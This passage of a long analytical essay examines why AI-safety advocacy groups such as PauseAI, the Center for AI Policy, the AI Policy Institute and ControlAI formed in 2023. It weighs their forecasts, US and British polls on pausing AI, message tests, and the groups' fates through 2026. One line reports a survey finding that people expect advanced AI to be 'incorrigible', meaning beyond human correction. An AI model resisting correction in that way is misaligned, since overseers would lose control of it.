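She wasn't sure why, but she thought a dispute with a company was easier to follow than a demand that governments coordinate. She planned her next protest for OpenAI partly for that reason. Reporters' preferences can therefore affect a campaign before they cover it. A count of the reasons given in news stories would probably overrepresent the misconduct of particular companies and underrepresent treaties, forecasts and research.

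Campaigners also simplify their own messages. Elmore thought her message at Meta was very clear, but people on Twitter suggested it was racist because she was supposedly claiming that foreign companies couldn't build such powerful models. She told Miles that advocates learn to avoid nuance because a qualification gives someone a chance to misquote them.

Miles disliked this, saying it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy he thought had at least a 20 per cent chance of making things worse. Elmore replied that people who see a "Pause AI" sign learn that AI is dangerous and that not building it is an option, rather than the details of a policy. She said a fellow organiser was unsure whether a pause was a good idea but more confident that campaigning for one was. If a reporter had asked him why he wanted a pause, his answer might not have explained why he was campaigning for one.

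Long conversations give people a chance to correct themselves. Elmore told Miles that the world's population generally preferred to avoid risks of this kind. The published version includes a note that the polls she had in mind were of Americans.

### Larsen's forecast for a federal committee

Founders spoke less about feelings to officials than to reporters. When PauseAI's volunteers protested outside the British government's Office for AI on 29 June 2023, PauseAI (2023) urged the government to lead on a pause. It then immediately quoted the experts' statement on extinction, relying on the authority of people whom ministers already took seriously.

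Thomas Larsen did this more thoroughly in a written comment to the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of experts that advises the American president. He sent it on 18 October 2023, the day before the committee met. It is the only comment for that meeting in *NAIAC Public Comments*, the official list kept by NIST, the US standards agency.

Larsen (2023) wrote that there was a significant chance that AI would pose significant threats to national security in the next 3 to 10 years. He first cited the computing power used to train advanced systems, which had been growing by about 4.2 times a year. The largest training runs cost around $100 million, and some developers were planning $1 billion runs for 2024.

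At that rate, computing power would grow about 74-fold in three years and about 1.7 million-fold in ten. Even if computing became no cheaper, three years of growth would turn a $100 million training run into one costing $7.4 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. Ten years of growth is harder to imagine, because a single run would cost about $1.7 trillion even if computing became a hundred times cheaper. The trend therefore supports the near end of Larsen's range better than it supports ten more years of the same growth, although better training methods could make AI more capable without that growth.

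Larsen next argued that AI was starting to speed up AI research. Companies already used it to automate parts of the work. Better AI would contribute more, and the resulting products would attract more investment, which would pay for still more research. Linking to a report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he wrote that economic growth models forecast possible "massive leaps" in capabilities within the decade, taking only months. A feedback loop like this could make AI progress much faster than the computing trend alone suggests, but how much faster depends on how much of the research AI can do, which the comment does not estimate.

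Larsen then conceded that forecasting was difficult and that past predictions had been wrong in both directions, linking, among other things, to a 2015 prediction of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. He concluded only that it was unwise to be highly confident that smarter-than-human AI was far away. That claim is much easier to defend than a specific date, and it is enough to justify much of what he wanted, because a government that can't rule out an emergency within ten years has reason to prepare for one.

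Larsen quoted Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the state of alignment. Altman had said that people "probably aren't even close to knowing" how to align a superintelligence. Larsen had been an alignment researcher and had argued a year earlier that current approaches seemed unlikely to work, but he mentioned only that his team had experience in AI safety research. Officials were more likely to have heard of Altman, who also had less to gain from making his own product sound dangerous. However, the quotation shows only that the problem was unsolved.

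Larsen added that even if alignment succeeded, people might use AI to develop biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Besides the licensing office he had proposed in August, he asked for a registry of advanced chips and stricter export controls. He also wanted countries to agree not to develop smarter-than-human AI until adequate safety techniques existed.

### Why the dates appeared in October

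Seven weeks earlier, in CAIP's launch post, Larsen had written about a policy window and given no date for dangerous AI.

| | Launch post, 28 August | Comment to the committee, 18 October |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Possible recruits, donors and allies | Expert advisers to the president |
| When AI might become dangerous | No date | A significant chance within 3 to 10 years |
| Political opportunity | A policy window | None |
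| Extinction | The stated motive for the group's ideas | No use of the word; "national security" appears five times |
| Alignment | Governments may have to prevent unsafe AI for years | Unsolved, in Altman's words |

Larsen probably didn't adopt short timelines between August and October, since he and his co-authors had already written in the November 2022 essay that they expected AGI in 5 to 15 years. That range isn't directly comparable to the one in the comment, because AI could threaten national security before it reached AGI. Still, he had evidently thought about dates long before CAIP's launch and decided not to give one there.

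He may have tailored his arguments to each audience. A 3-to-10-year forecast gives officials a reason to act, but it would be odd and slightly rude to tell them that their own interest may soon fade. Recruits and donors, many of whom already believed that AGI was near, needed to hear that lobbying could work.

Or he may have been answering a different question. The Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), in the version CAIP posted on its website on 8 November, notes in its introduction that federal law directs the committee to advise on "progress toward artificial general intelligence", and calls this topic one inspiration for the comment. Anyone writing to the committee about AGI would naturally discuss how soon it might arrive, and would be unlikely to discuss the job market for lobbyists.

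The second explanation fits the dates better, because the subject was in the committee's remit whatever Larsen thought would persuade it, but the tactical explanation better fits his vocabulary. CAIP had told its supporters that it was open with policymakers about extinction, yet Larsen left the word out of a comment about catastrophic AI, which nothing in the committee's remit required him to do. He may have been blunter in meetings, and "catastrophic" is hardly reassuring, but officials already know how to act on the phrase "national security".

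CAIP was also a little imprecise about other people's forecasts when it addressed the public. In the November introduction, it wrote that Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg, "expects to see AGI by 2028". Miotti and Wasil had reported that Legg gave it a 50 per cent chance. "Expects" can mean an even chance, but most visitors to the website would take it to mean a higher one.

Other documents could show which explanation of the dates is right. If CAIP gave the same range to agencies that had asked only about export rules, for example, it was probably using the forecast as a standard argument for officials. If it mentioned dates only when somebody asked about AGI, and gave recruits the same 3 to 10 years when they asked, the difference came from what it was asked. The most revealing evidence would be a range that changed with the audience, such as a shorter one for a worried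 senator and a longer one for a sceptical senator. Drafts of the launch post would also help, since Larsen might have included a date and then removed it.

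## Opinion polls and message tests

Some founders said that the public was on their side, and polls had found that Americans wanted rules for AI long before any of these groups existed. *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports that 71 per cent of Americans told the polling firm Morning Consult in 2017 that there should be national regulations on AI. AI Impacts also lists a 2021 Pew poll of 10,260 people, in which 37 per cent felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 18 per cent felt more excited than concerned. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Harris poll for the research organisation MITRE found that 82 per cent supported government regulation.

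Majority support for regulation already existed in 2017, so it does not by itself explain why the campaigns began in 2023. Fear of extinction had grown slowly. Monmouth University found in early 2023 that 55 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the human race, compared with 44 per cent in 2015. Pollsters had no reason to ask about a pause until the Future of Life Institute's letter called for one in March 2023.

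### One pause, several wordings

YouGov (2023), a polling company, asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Forty-one per cent supported a pause strongly, 28 per cent supported it somewhat, and 13 per cent opposed it.

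Critics pointed out that the question mentioned only people who wanted a pause. YouGov responded with an experiment on 7–11 April, randomly giving each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions. The first left out the letter, the second repeated the original question, and the third added critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research.

Three days after that experiment ended, the think tank Rethink Priorities ran its own poll. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) describes a more cautious question, which told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and included an objection from others.

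| Poll | Date in 2023 | Sample | What people were asked about | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April | 20,810 US adults | Six-month pause, citing the letter | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov | 7–11 April | About a third of 1,000 citizens | Six-month pause, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov | 7–11 April | About a third of 1,000 citizens | Six-month pause, citing the letter | 61% | 19% |
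| YouGov | 7–11 April | About a third of 1,000 citizens | Six-month pause, citing the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| Elsey and Moss | 14 April | 2,444 US adults | Pause on some AI research, with both sides | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute | 18–21 July | 1,001 US voters | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

(YouGov reported 57 per cent for the question without arguments, while Elsey and Moss later cited 58, which is probably a matter of rounding.)

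YouGov concluded that wording made little difference. Only about 330 people saw each version, so chance alone could move any of those three figures by five points or more, and the gaps between them mean very little. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall in support for the original question, from 69 to 61 per cent in about a week. Just before that question, the first poll asked whether AI would become more intelligent than humans, and the second asked about human extinction. One might expect the extinction question to make a pause more attractive, yet support was lower in the second poll. Support may have been higher on 3 April because news of the letter was fresher.

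Elsey and Moss thought their more neutral framing might explain their lower figure. They also let people choose a neutral answer, which 20 per cent did. YouGov offered only support, opposition or "not sure", so some of its mild supporters might have chosen a neutral answer if they'd had the option.

The public was receptive to a pause in the sense that supporters outnumbered opponents by roughly two to one or more in every version of the question. Whether a majority wanted one depended on which version was asked. PauseAI said in Brussels that more than 60 per cent of Americans favoured a pause, which fairly reflected YouGov's results but not all the evidence. Elsey and Moss published their 51 per cent figure on 22 May, the day before the protest, probably too late for the press release to include it.

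### AIPI's choice of headline

The AI Policy Institute's results need a closer look than other sponsors' because it existed partly to show politicians that regulation was popular. It commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 voters on 18–21 July, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.3 points. That margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not the effects of question wording or of relying on people who volunteered to answer surveys online.

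In its launch release, AIPI said that 72 per cent of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8 per cent preferred speeding it up. The two figures seem to come from different questions. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists one question on which, after reading brief arguments, 82 per cent of respondents wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8 per cent wanted to speed up. On another, 72 per cent wanted to slow development and deployment, and 12 per cent wanted them to go faster. Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* also gives 82 to 8. The mismatch looks like carelessness rather than spin, since 82 to 8 would have supported AIPI's case more strongly.

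The same release contains a second discrepancy. The headline puts the share of voters who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe at 83 per cent, but the list of findings puts it at 86 per cent, the figure the Washington Examiner printed. The three-point difference doesn't affect any argument, but anyone quoting the result should check it against the full tables of answers.

AIPI also reported that 76 per cent of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, with Republicans and Democrats almost level. Someone who sees a one per cent chance of this in the next 500 years can agree that it "could eventually" happen, so the figure does not show how many voters had short timelines.

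The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) launched with the finding that 72 per cent of respondents wanted to slow AI down, and that choice is more revealing than its figures. Its result on a legally enforced pause, which was close to that of Rethink Priorities, appeared in a second release, where AIPI described support as "about half". The same release reported that 64 per cent of voters favoured a package of licensing for advanced AI developers, safety tests for their models and audits by independent experts. This was encouraging for Thomas Larsen, who proposed a licensing authority a few weeks later, although a voter who liked only the audits might have said yes to the whole package.

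An advocacy group that sponsors a poll doesn't always get the most favorable result. Enthusiasm for a pause was highest in YouGov's own April poll and lowest in AIPI's. But AIPI could choose which questions to ask and which answers to lead with.

The Sentience Institute, a research group interested in the moral status of AI, asked more plainly about the speed of AI development. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a survey of 1,099 American adults, carried out between May and July as a supplement to the institute's AIMS survey. Forty-nine per cent thought development was too fast, 30 per cent thought the pace was fine, 2.5 per cent thought it too slow, and the rest weren't sure. The 49 per cent is well below AIPI's 72 per cent, perhaps because AIMS let people say the pace was fine.

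AIMS also shows people's tendency to agree with whatever is put to them. Seventy-one per cent supported government regulation that slows AI down, but when asked instead whether they opposed such regulation, 37 per cent said they did. Those add up to 108 per cent, so some of the answers must be politeness or inattention. On many of these items, Pauketat and colleagues also excluded people without an opinion from the percentages, which makes agreement look more widespread than it was.

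### Support without much worry

Elsey and Moss asked people how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and 72 per cent said only a little or not at all. Eleven days earlier, YouGov had found 46 per cent at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Both results can be right because, as Elsey and Moss noted, someone who says she is concerned about extinction may mean that she thinks it likely, that she often worries about it, or just that it would be very bad.

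Concern about AI looks smaller still beside concern about other threats. In its second April poll, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. When Elsey and Moss asked people to choose the single most likely cause, 4 per cent picked AI and 42 per cent picked nuclear war.

YouGov also found that naming a danger makes people more afraid of it. Only 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction by nuclear weapons is one way for the human race to end. Elsey and Moss worried that polls on such an unfamiliar subject could pick up "pseudo-opinions", which people form only because somebody has asked. AI Impacts gives an extreme case, in which the median estimate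 of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent in one survey and 15 per cent in another.

Support for a pause may have been sincere, but people gave up nothing by expressing it and had not weighed it against anything else. Salience measures that trade-off, and AI's salience was very low. AI Impacts, citing Gallup's regular question about the most important problem facing the country, put AI at less than 1 per cent.

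People may also have supported a pause for reasons that had little to do with extinction. YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity, yet in Rethink Priorities' poll the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause. Women were more sceptical than men that AI would ever surpass human intelligence, but more supportive of a pause. Elsey and Moss found that people who expected extinction were likelier to support a pause, so that fear explained some of the support. Many of the other supporters may have just disliked the pace of change, and it is easier to agree with a campaign group about that than about its forecasts.

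Fear of extinction did not rise during 2023 either. When YouGov repeated its question to 1,989 American adults on 20 November, 18 per cent were very concerned and 25 per cent somewhat concerned, slightly fewer than in April. Between the two polls, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the Statement on AI Risk and Britain had held its summit. Officials had become far more attentive over those months, so founders who said in the autumn that the time was right had better grounds for saying so if they meant ministers and legislators rather than the public.

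### Which polls existed before each group

A poll can't have prompted a founder who acted before anyone took it.

| Group or campaigner | First public date in 2023 | Pause polls published by then | Could polls have been the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for AI Safety | By 1 April | None | No |
| Holly Elmore, later of PauseAI US | Began in April | YouGov's first, and perhaps its second | Yes, by her own account |
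| PauseAI | May | YouGov's two | Possible, but its founder credits GPT-4 |
| AI Policy Institute | August | Those and Rethink Priorities' | Not its own poll, though earlier ones might have been |
| Center for AI Policy | 28 August | Those and AIPI's | Perhaps for the timing, since Larsen wanted to delay AGI by November 2022 |
| ControlAI | October | All of the above | Possible, but it says it formed to oppose scaling policies |

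Nik Samoylov is the clearest case of a founder who was probably not inspired by polls. His post was online at least two days before YouGov asked its first question about a pause. He could have seen older polls on regulation, but he wrote that the public did not yet understand the danger, which someone inspired by a poll would be unlikely to say.

Elmore is the only one for whom both the dates and her own account suggest that polls were a cause. PauseAI, AIPI and ControlAI all used polls to press their case, but it is much harder to find evidence that polls led to their founding. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* collects results for campaigners to quote, including a Public First finding that British people put the chance of extinction from AI at 9 per cent. Groups would collect these results whether or not polls had influenced their founders.

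### Samoylov's billboards and radio advertisement

Samoylov knew how to run surveys from his day job, and after launching he used them to find out what would persuade people. He told supporters that he wanted to produce a handbook on explaining the risk of extinction and arguing for a moratorium. They could submit their own narratives for him to test on the public. He also tested billboards in surveys and ran a trial radio advertisement on two stations in Cairns, in northern Australia. He learned early on that the advertisement had to mention AI several times, because some listeners would tune in halfway through.

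The campaign also tracked opinion about the arguments themselves. In a second wave of its survey, on 27–28 August, the perceived risk of extinction held steady. The campaign said that more Americans than before "seem" to accept that AGI will arrive soon and that advanced AI will be incorrigible, meaning that people could not correct it once it had gone wrong. However, a change between two waves can easily be noise.

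Other evidence suggests that people accept short timelines almost too readily. The median respondent in AIMS expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The researchers didn't define these terms and excluded anyone who thought these things would never happen. Putting AGI three years before human-level AI suggests many people were guessing what the terms meant. AI Impacts thought it implausible that people really believed a five-year forecast, because most didn't expect a machine to take over their own job soon.

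A campaigner who told the public that AGI was close would therefore have met little resistance and little reaction. PauseAI's London slogans in May contained no forecasts, although one might expect groups that chose their words by test results to use such an easy claim everywhere. Samoylov called for a halt before he tested anything and continued to do so afterwards, so his tests probably affected the wording of his advertisements more than the reasons in them.

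### Extinction warnings and nearer harms

Some critics of the 2023 campaigns feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Warnings of existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms.

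This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. The two subjects could still compete for things that are limited, such as legislative committee hearings and space on a newspaper's front page.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggested this was because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how extinction relates to their own lives.

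A British trial by the Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, had a similar result in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction scored 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so at least some of the willingness was genuine.

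These results came too late to guide anyone in 2023, but they help in judging whether the founders were sincere. Groups that wanted only to attract supporters would have done better to talk about jobs and children. AIPI noted in its launch release that much of the public debate was about jobs, then said it would concentrate on catastrophe and extinction instead. PauseAI opened its Brussels press release with extinction. The groups may have wrongly assumed that the most frightening message would be the most effective, but the simpler explanation is that extinction was what worried them.

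### American and British opinion in 2025 and 2026

Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and found that worry about AI had been rising since its first polls in 2023, but that a majority still worried only a little or less.

Awareness of the extinction argument has grown as well. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* estimates that it rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent a year later, and 24 per cent in the latest survey. That survey had only 300 participants, and the researchers call their method rough and put little weight on the 24 per cent by itself. They still think it unlikely that a majority would support regulation aimed specifically at extinction.

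Some figures are rising, but the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. A change in the question or the sample may partly explain such a steep drop, but it is still a reason not to assume that fear of AI grows with its abilities.

Support for regulation is as high as ever. In October 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026, in which majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. Eighty-six per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, though probably few people would ask for AI without one. In Britain,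 89 per cent want an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

People don't seem to need the extinction argument to reach these views. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the commercial research firm Engagious, describes a first round of tests in which respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The same messages did not do enough to make such risks seem plausible.

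AI has become a salient public issue mainly in one respect, opposition to local data centres, which the founders of 2023 did not campaign on. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. More than 800 local groups are organising against them, mostly over water, noise and electricity bills. In one small Pennsylvania town, over 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre, and the project was dropped.

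## What the founders and groups have said and done since

The founders have had three years since 2023 to act on their reasons, change them or forget them. Groups that wanted to use a policy window had to decide what to do when no law passed, and those that expected danger within a few years had to decide what to do in that time. These decisions help show which reasons their plans depended on.

What founders now say about 2023 is less reliable. People misremember dates even when they have no motive to. The accounts of how long Meindertsma had been interested in AI already differed, and his biography on Clearer Thinking gives a third, "several years" of reading about AI safety. Hindsight can also change memories, so a campaigner who knows that Congress passed nothing may recall its interest in 2023 as weaker or briefer than it seemed at the time.

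The need for money also makes the groups' later statements and conduct harder to interpret. The fullest later accounts from CAIP and PauseAI are both fundraising appeals, written when CAIP had enough money for a few weeks and PauseAI for about four months. Donors want to hear that the work is urgent and can succeed, and that nobody else will pay for it. Groups can't tailor their conduct to an audience as easily as their statements, but they tend to do what donors will fund. AIPI was still commissioning polls in June 2026, as it had said it would, which could reflect its founder's convictions or just a steady demand for polls.

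### A window that had already closed

In August 2023, Larsen wrote in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* as if the policy window were still open. His successor, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in a May 2025 funding appeal that a window had "arguably" opened in spring 2023, when Congress panicked over warnings from Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman. He said safety advocates wasted it because they had neither a concrete policy nor a political network. He also wrote that CAIP launched in June 2023, two months before its public announcement, with four volunteers who had no political experience.

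By Green-Lowe's account, CAIP missed the best part of the window it had promised to use. He may be right, but he was writing when CAIP had about $150,000 in the bank and costs of $133,000 a month, and a wasted opportunity is a strong argument for funding a lobby to be ready for the next one.

He said Congress had done very little about the risk. It had spent much of the previous two years on two non-binding reports that used the words "existential" and "alignment" only in two footnotes dismissing the danger. Many congressional staffers had never heard that AI could be catastrophic. When CAIP raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, it tended to get "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". CAIP had plenty of experience to draw on, having held 406 congressional meetings by then, but it was promoting a moderate bill and so had some reason to stress how badly a radical one would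 be received.

Staff were more interested in mandatory safety audits. Some offices invited CAIP back to meet more senior people, and three accepted its edits to their bills. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe attributed to an unusually unproductive Congress. The belief that politicians would listen was therefore partly right, but they listened mainly to modest proposals.

CAIP responded by rewriting its bill and waiting. The April 2025 version was meant to appeal to Republicans and relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. A small government office would check the audits and could block a new AI system if it wasn't satisfied. The bill still included hardware monitoring and emergency powers. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP wasn't asking for a pause but wanted the government to be able to impose one. Otherwise officials would need several months just to hire experts,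 find out who owned the advanced chips and decide which models counted as advanced.

He no longer aimed to pass the bill in any particular year. He wanted legislators to be comfortable with CAIP's proposals, so that they would turn to those proposals once a mass movement or a disaster made them want to act. This closely resembles Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs lying in wait with a solution.

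CAIP therefore kept Larsen's central aim, a government able to stop dangerous AI, after the window closed. The bill was weaker because CAIP was asking for as much as it thought Congress would consider. Green-Lowe conceded that a global moratorium would probably protect people better if anyone could enact and enforce it, so the weaker bill doesn't show that CAIP had become less worried.

### Why CAIP closed and why Larsen left

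The appeal did not raise enough. Jakub Kraus wrote in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, CAIP's farewell newsletter, that the group was closing for lack of funds, though new donations might still revive it. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, an AI policy news round-up, gave the same reason.

Kraus also wrote that CAIP's work was based on the beliefs that AI could already do things that would have looked like science fiction 75 years ago, that companies were spending vast sums on chips to make it more powerful, and that Congress hadn't prepared for it. The first two concern the speed of progress, although Kraus gave no date for dangerous AI. He didn't mention failures in alignment research, but he was writing a policy newsletter, and many of his readers wouldn't have followed the subject.

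CAIP's closure is better evidence of donors' views than of voters' or legislators'. Green-Lowe listed eight funders he had approached without success. Some told him that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. Others preferred different projects or had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding. None gave him a specific criticism of its work. In 2024, by contrast, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call.

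Larsen had left by then, in the spring of 2024 and less than a year after starting CAIP, according to Green-Lowe's reply to readers who wondered why donors had lost interest. As Green-Lowe understood it, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, and thought CAIP was too weak to achieve its mission in the short time he believed remained before superintelligence. Green-Lowe thought Larsen also wanted to do research, long-form writing and forecasting, which CAIP didn't need much of. But he also agreed with a reader who attributed the departure mostly to private reasons.

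If the account is right, short timelines helped persuade Larsen to leave politics, although they had earlier been part of his case for slowing AI down. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years rather than 15 may decide that lobbying Congress is too slow. We can't tell whether Larsen had come to expect superintelligence sooner or to expect Congress to take longer. Green-Lowe also thought CAIP would most likely fail, but he stayed because he thought even a small chance of success was worth the effort.

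Larsen became a researcher at the AI Futures Project and co-wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario forecast, according to *Thomas Larsen*, a short biography from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He did not return to technical safety research, which he had previously done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Yudkowsky. His move to forecasting is some evidence that timelines mattered a great deal to him, and his staying away from alignment research fits the doubts he expressed in 2022. He may also have moved because he was better at forecasting than at running a lobbying group.

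### PauseAI's search for constituents

On its website, PauseAI now gives one reason for its founding: Meindertsma "couldn't ignore the existential risks from artificial intelligence any longer". In Brussels in May 2023, the group had given journalists exam results, a poll and an explanation of the race between companies. The website version includes only the severity of the danger and perhaps a sense of duty. "Any longer" suggests that something had changed, as Meindertsma told Greenberg it had, but a visitor to the site couldn't tell whether a new forecast had moved him.

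Meindertsma now chairs PauseAI's board, and Maxime Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years, runs the organisation. In their 2026 appeal for funds, PauseAI's leaders argued that politicians who accept the danger fail to act because no organised group of voters is pressing them to. They imagined a member of the European Parliament who finds a briefing on AI convincing and then returns to the issues her constituents write to her about.

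PauseAI's real example came from a conference it held at the European Parliament in February 2026. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. She is only one politician, and such a request can be a polite way to say no. PauseAI also had an interest in the argument, since it was asking donors to help it build public support. Still, the example fits the polls, in which large majorities favour regulation but few people treat AI as a priority.

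In 2023 PauseAI argued that governments should act because most Americans supported a pause. By 2026 its leaders thought that concern about AI was widespread but almost entirely unorganised, and that politicians would ignore it until campaigners organised it into something that could influence a vote. Elmore had already complained in September 2023 that public concern wasn't organised.

PauseAI has also started talking about jobs, a subject that did better in message tests, though it still warns about extinction. Its 2026 campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses fear of unemployment to introduce people to the risk of catastrophe. A researcher who saw only that campaign could easily conclude that PauseAI's founders were mainly worried about unemployment.

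The appeal's history of PauseAI also included little about PauseAI US. A reader complained that nobody could evaluate the global group without understanding its American counterpart. A staff member replied that the two groups were separate and that more would follow. PauseAI's own website nevertheless lists PauseAI US among its national chapters, with Elmore as its executive director.

### A plan B for alignment

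Joseph Miller, who co-wrote the October 2023 essay with thirteen questions about protesting and now leads PauseAI UK, explained on LessWrong in spring 2024 why he favored mass protest. He hoped researchers would have robust ways to align AI by the time OpenAI began training GPT-6, but he wrote that few alignment researchers expected this. He argued that the world therefore needed a backup plan, and he proposed mass protest as that plan.

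That is about as close as these campaigners later came to expressing disillusionment with technical research. Miller was relying on the researchers' own expectations and judging their work against the arrival of GPT-6. With twenty more years before then, the same research might have looked adequate to him. He also liked protest because, unlike alignment research, it needed no new ideas, and because campaigners didn't need anyone's permission.

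Miller put the chance that GPT-5 would cause human extinction at about 1 in 10,000, which he considered roughly acceptable given the benefits of AI. One reader was appalled, pointing out that with 8 billion people alive, this amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Another reader put the risk at about 1 per cent and called that unacceptably high. GPT-5 was released in 2025 and did not cause human extinction, which was by far the more likely outcome under both estimates.

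Miller argued that it was worth starting in 2024 because a protest movement takes time to build. He remembered somebody asking, just after ChatGPT came out, why the alignment community hadn't been ready for the sudden public interest. He expected another surge of interest when people realised that AI was about to take their jobs, and he wanted a small movement already in place. Green-Lowe and PauseAI's present leaders have made much the same argument about being ready for the next opportunity. They probably believe it, but all of them were also asking readers for money or help.

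Another supporter, commenting on Miller's post, gave a simpler explanation: "the whole reason that PauseAI is happening now is short timelines". There is no evidence that this person spoke for the founders. Miller's post relied on both the public's existing support for a pause and the fear that the public would react too late.

In a later interview for a Future of Life Institute podcast, Elmore was asked why people should pause AI and gave a different basic reason, that "we don't know what we're doing". That reason is about how little people understand AI, and it would hold even if most people opposed a pause. It doesn't contradict her earlier comments about the polls, which had persuaded her to campaign for a pause but were not why she thought it was a good idea.

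### ControlAI, deepfakes and superintelligence

In October 2023, ControlAI warned that the world "may not have many years left". According to ControlAI, its next campaign, from December 2023 to June 2024, was against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. This seems an odd choice after that warning, because deepfakes do a great deal of harm but are not generally expected to cause human extinction.

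One explanation is that ControlAI's founders were less worried about short timelines than they said. Another is that campaigning against deepfakes gave the group a popular way to meet legislators and show that governments could regulate AI companies. The group's next campaign, to prevent superintelligence, is slight evidence for the second explanation. It began in March 2025 and was still running a year later, and a group that had lost interest in extinction would have had little reason to return to such a difficult cause.

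ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* said that supporters of the new campaign should first design policies to stop the development of superintelligence and the technologies leading to it. They should then explain those policies to everyone involved in making laws, including civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a position. ControlAI argued that people risked losing control over their future if companies built superintelligence "in the next few years". It gave no probability that they would.

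ControlAI's account of politicians has changed more. In its October 2023 paper, it described a "fleeting window" that was open partly because experts and the public already recognised the danger. It now says it exists because most decision-makers and most of the public are "still in the dark". Miotti also said in December 2025 that most lawmakers had not heard about superintelligence and its dangers, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Samoylov had given a similar reason when he launched his campaign in 2023.

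The two accounts are compatible if politicians are uninformed but easy to persuade. Andrea Miotti (2026) wrote in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 American congressional offices by March 2026. More than 110 British lawmakers had joined its coalition recognising superintelligence as a threat to national security. These are ControlAI's own figures, and it is much easier for a lawmaker to support a statement than to vote for a law that AI companies oppose. But ControlAI would have found it hard to recruit so many British lawmakers if most of them still thought the subject was laughable.

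The evidence from Washington is more mixed. Green-Lowe reported the blank stares in May 2025. ControlAI says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the need for a global prohibition of superintelligence, but it doesn't say in that summary how many agreed.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The announcement contrasts sharply with the laughter in the White House press room in March 2023, but it doesn't show that Congress is ready to pass the bill or that ControlAI had anything to do with it.

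### The forecasts of 2023, three years later

Some of the groups' premises were specific enough to check, at least in part.

| Premise or aim | Made in 2023 | Period covered | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI: effective hacking may be a few innovations away | May | None given | Models hack much better, but nobody defined "a few" |
| CAIP: a window for meaningful legislation | August | "This policy window" | CAIP closed in 2025 without the law it wanted |
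| CAIP: a significant chance of significant threats to national security | October | October 2026 to October 2033 | Too early to judge |
| ControlAI: many experts think extreme dangers plausible | October | About October 2025 to October 2028 | Period under way |
| ControlAI: a treaty among most major AI powers | October | Within 12 months of the Bletchley summit | Missed |

CAIP's forecast will be difficult to judge even after the period ends. Larsen sent his comment to the federal committee on 18 October 2023, so his range of 3 to 10 years runs from October 2026 to October 2033. He forecast only "a significant chance", which could have existed even if nothing happens by then. He also didn't say how large a threat would have to be to count as significant, so people could disagree about whether an AI-assisted attack during that period had proved him right.

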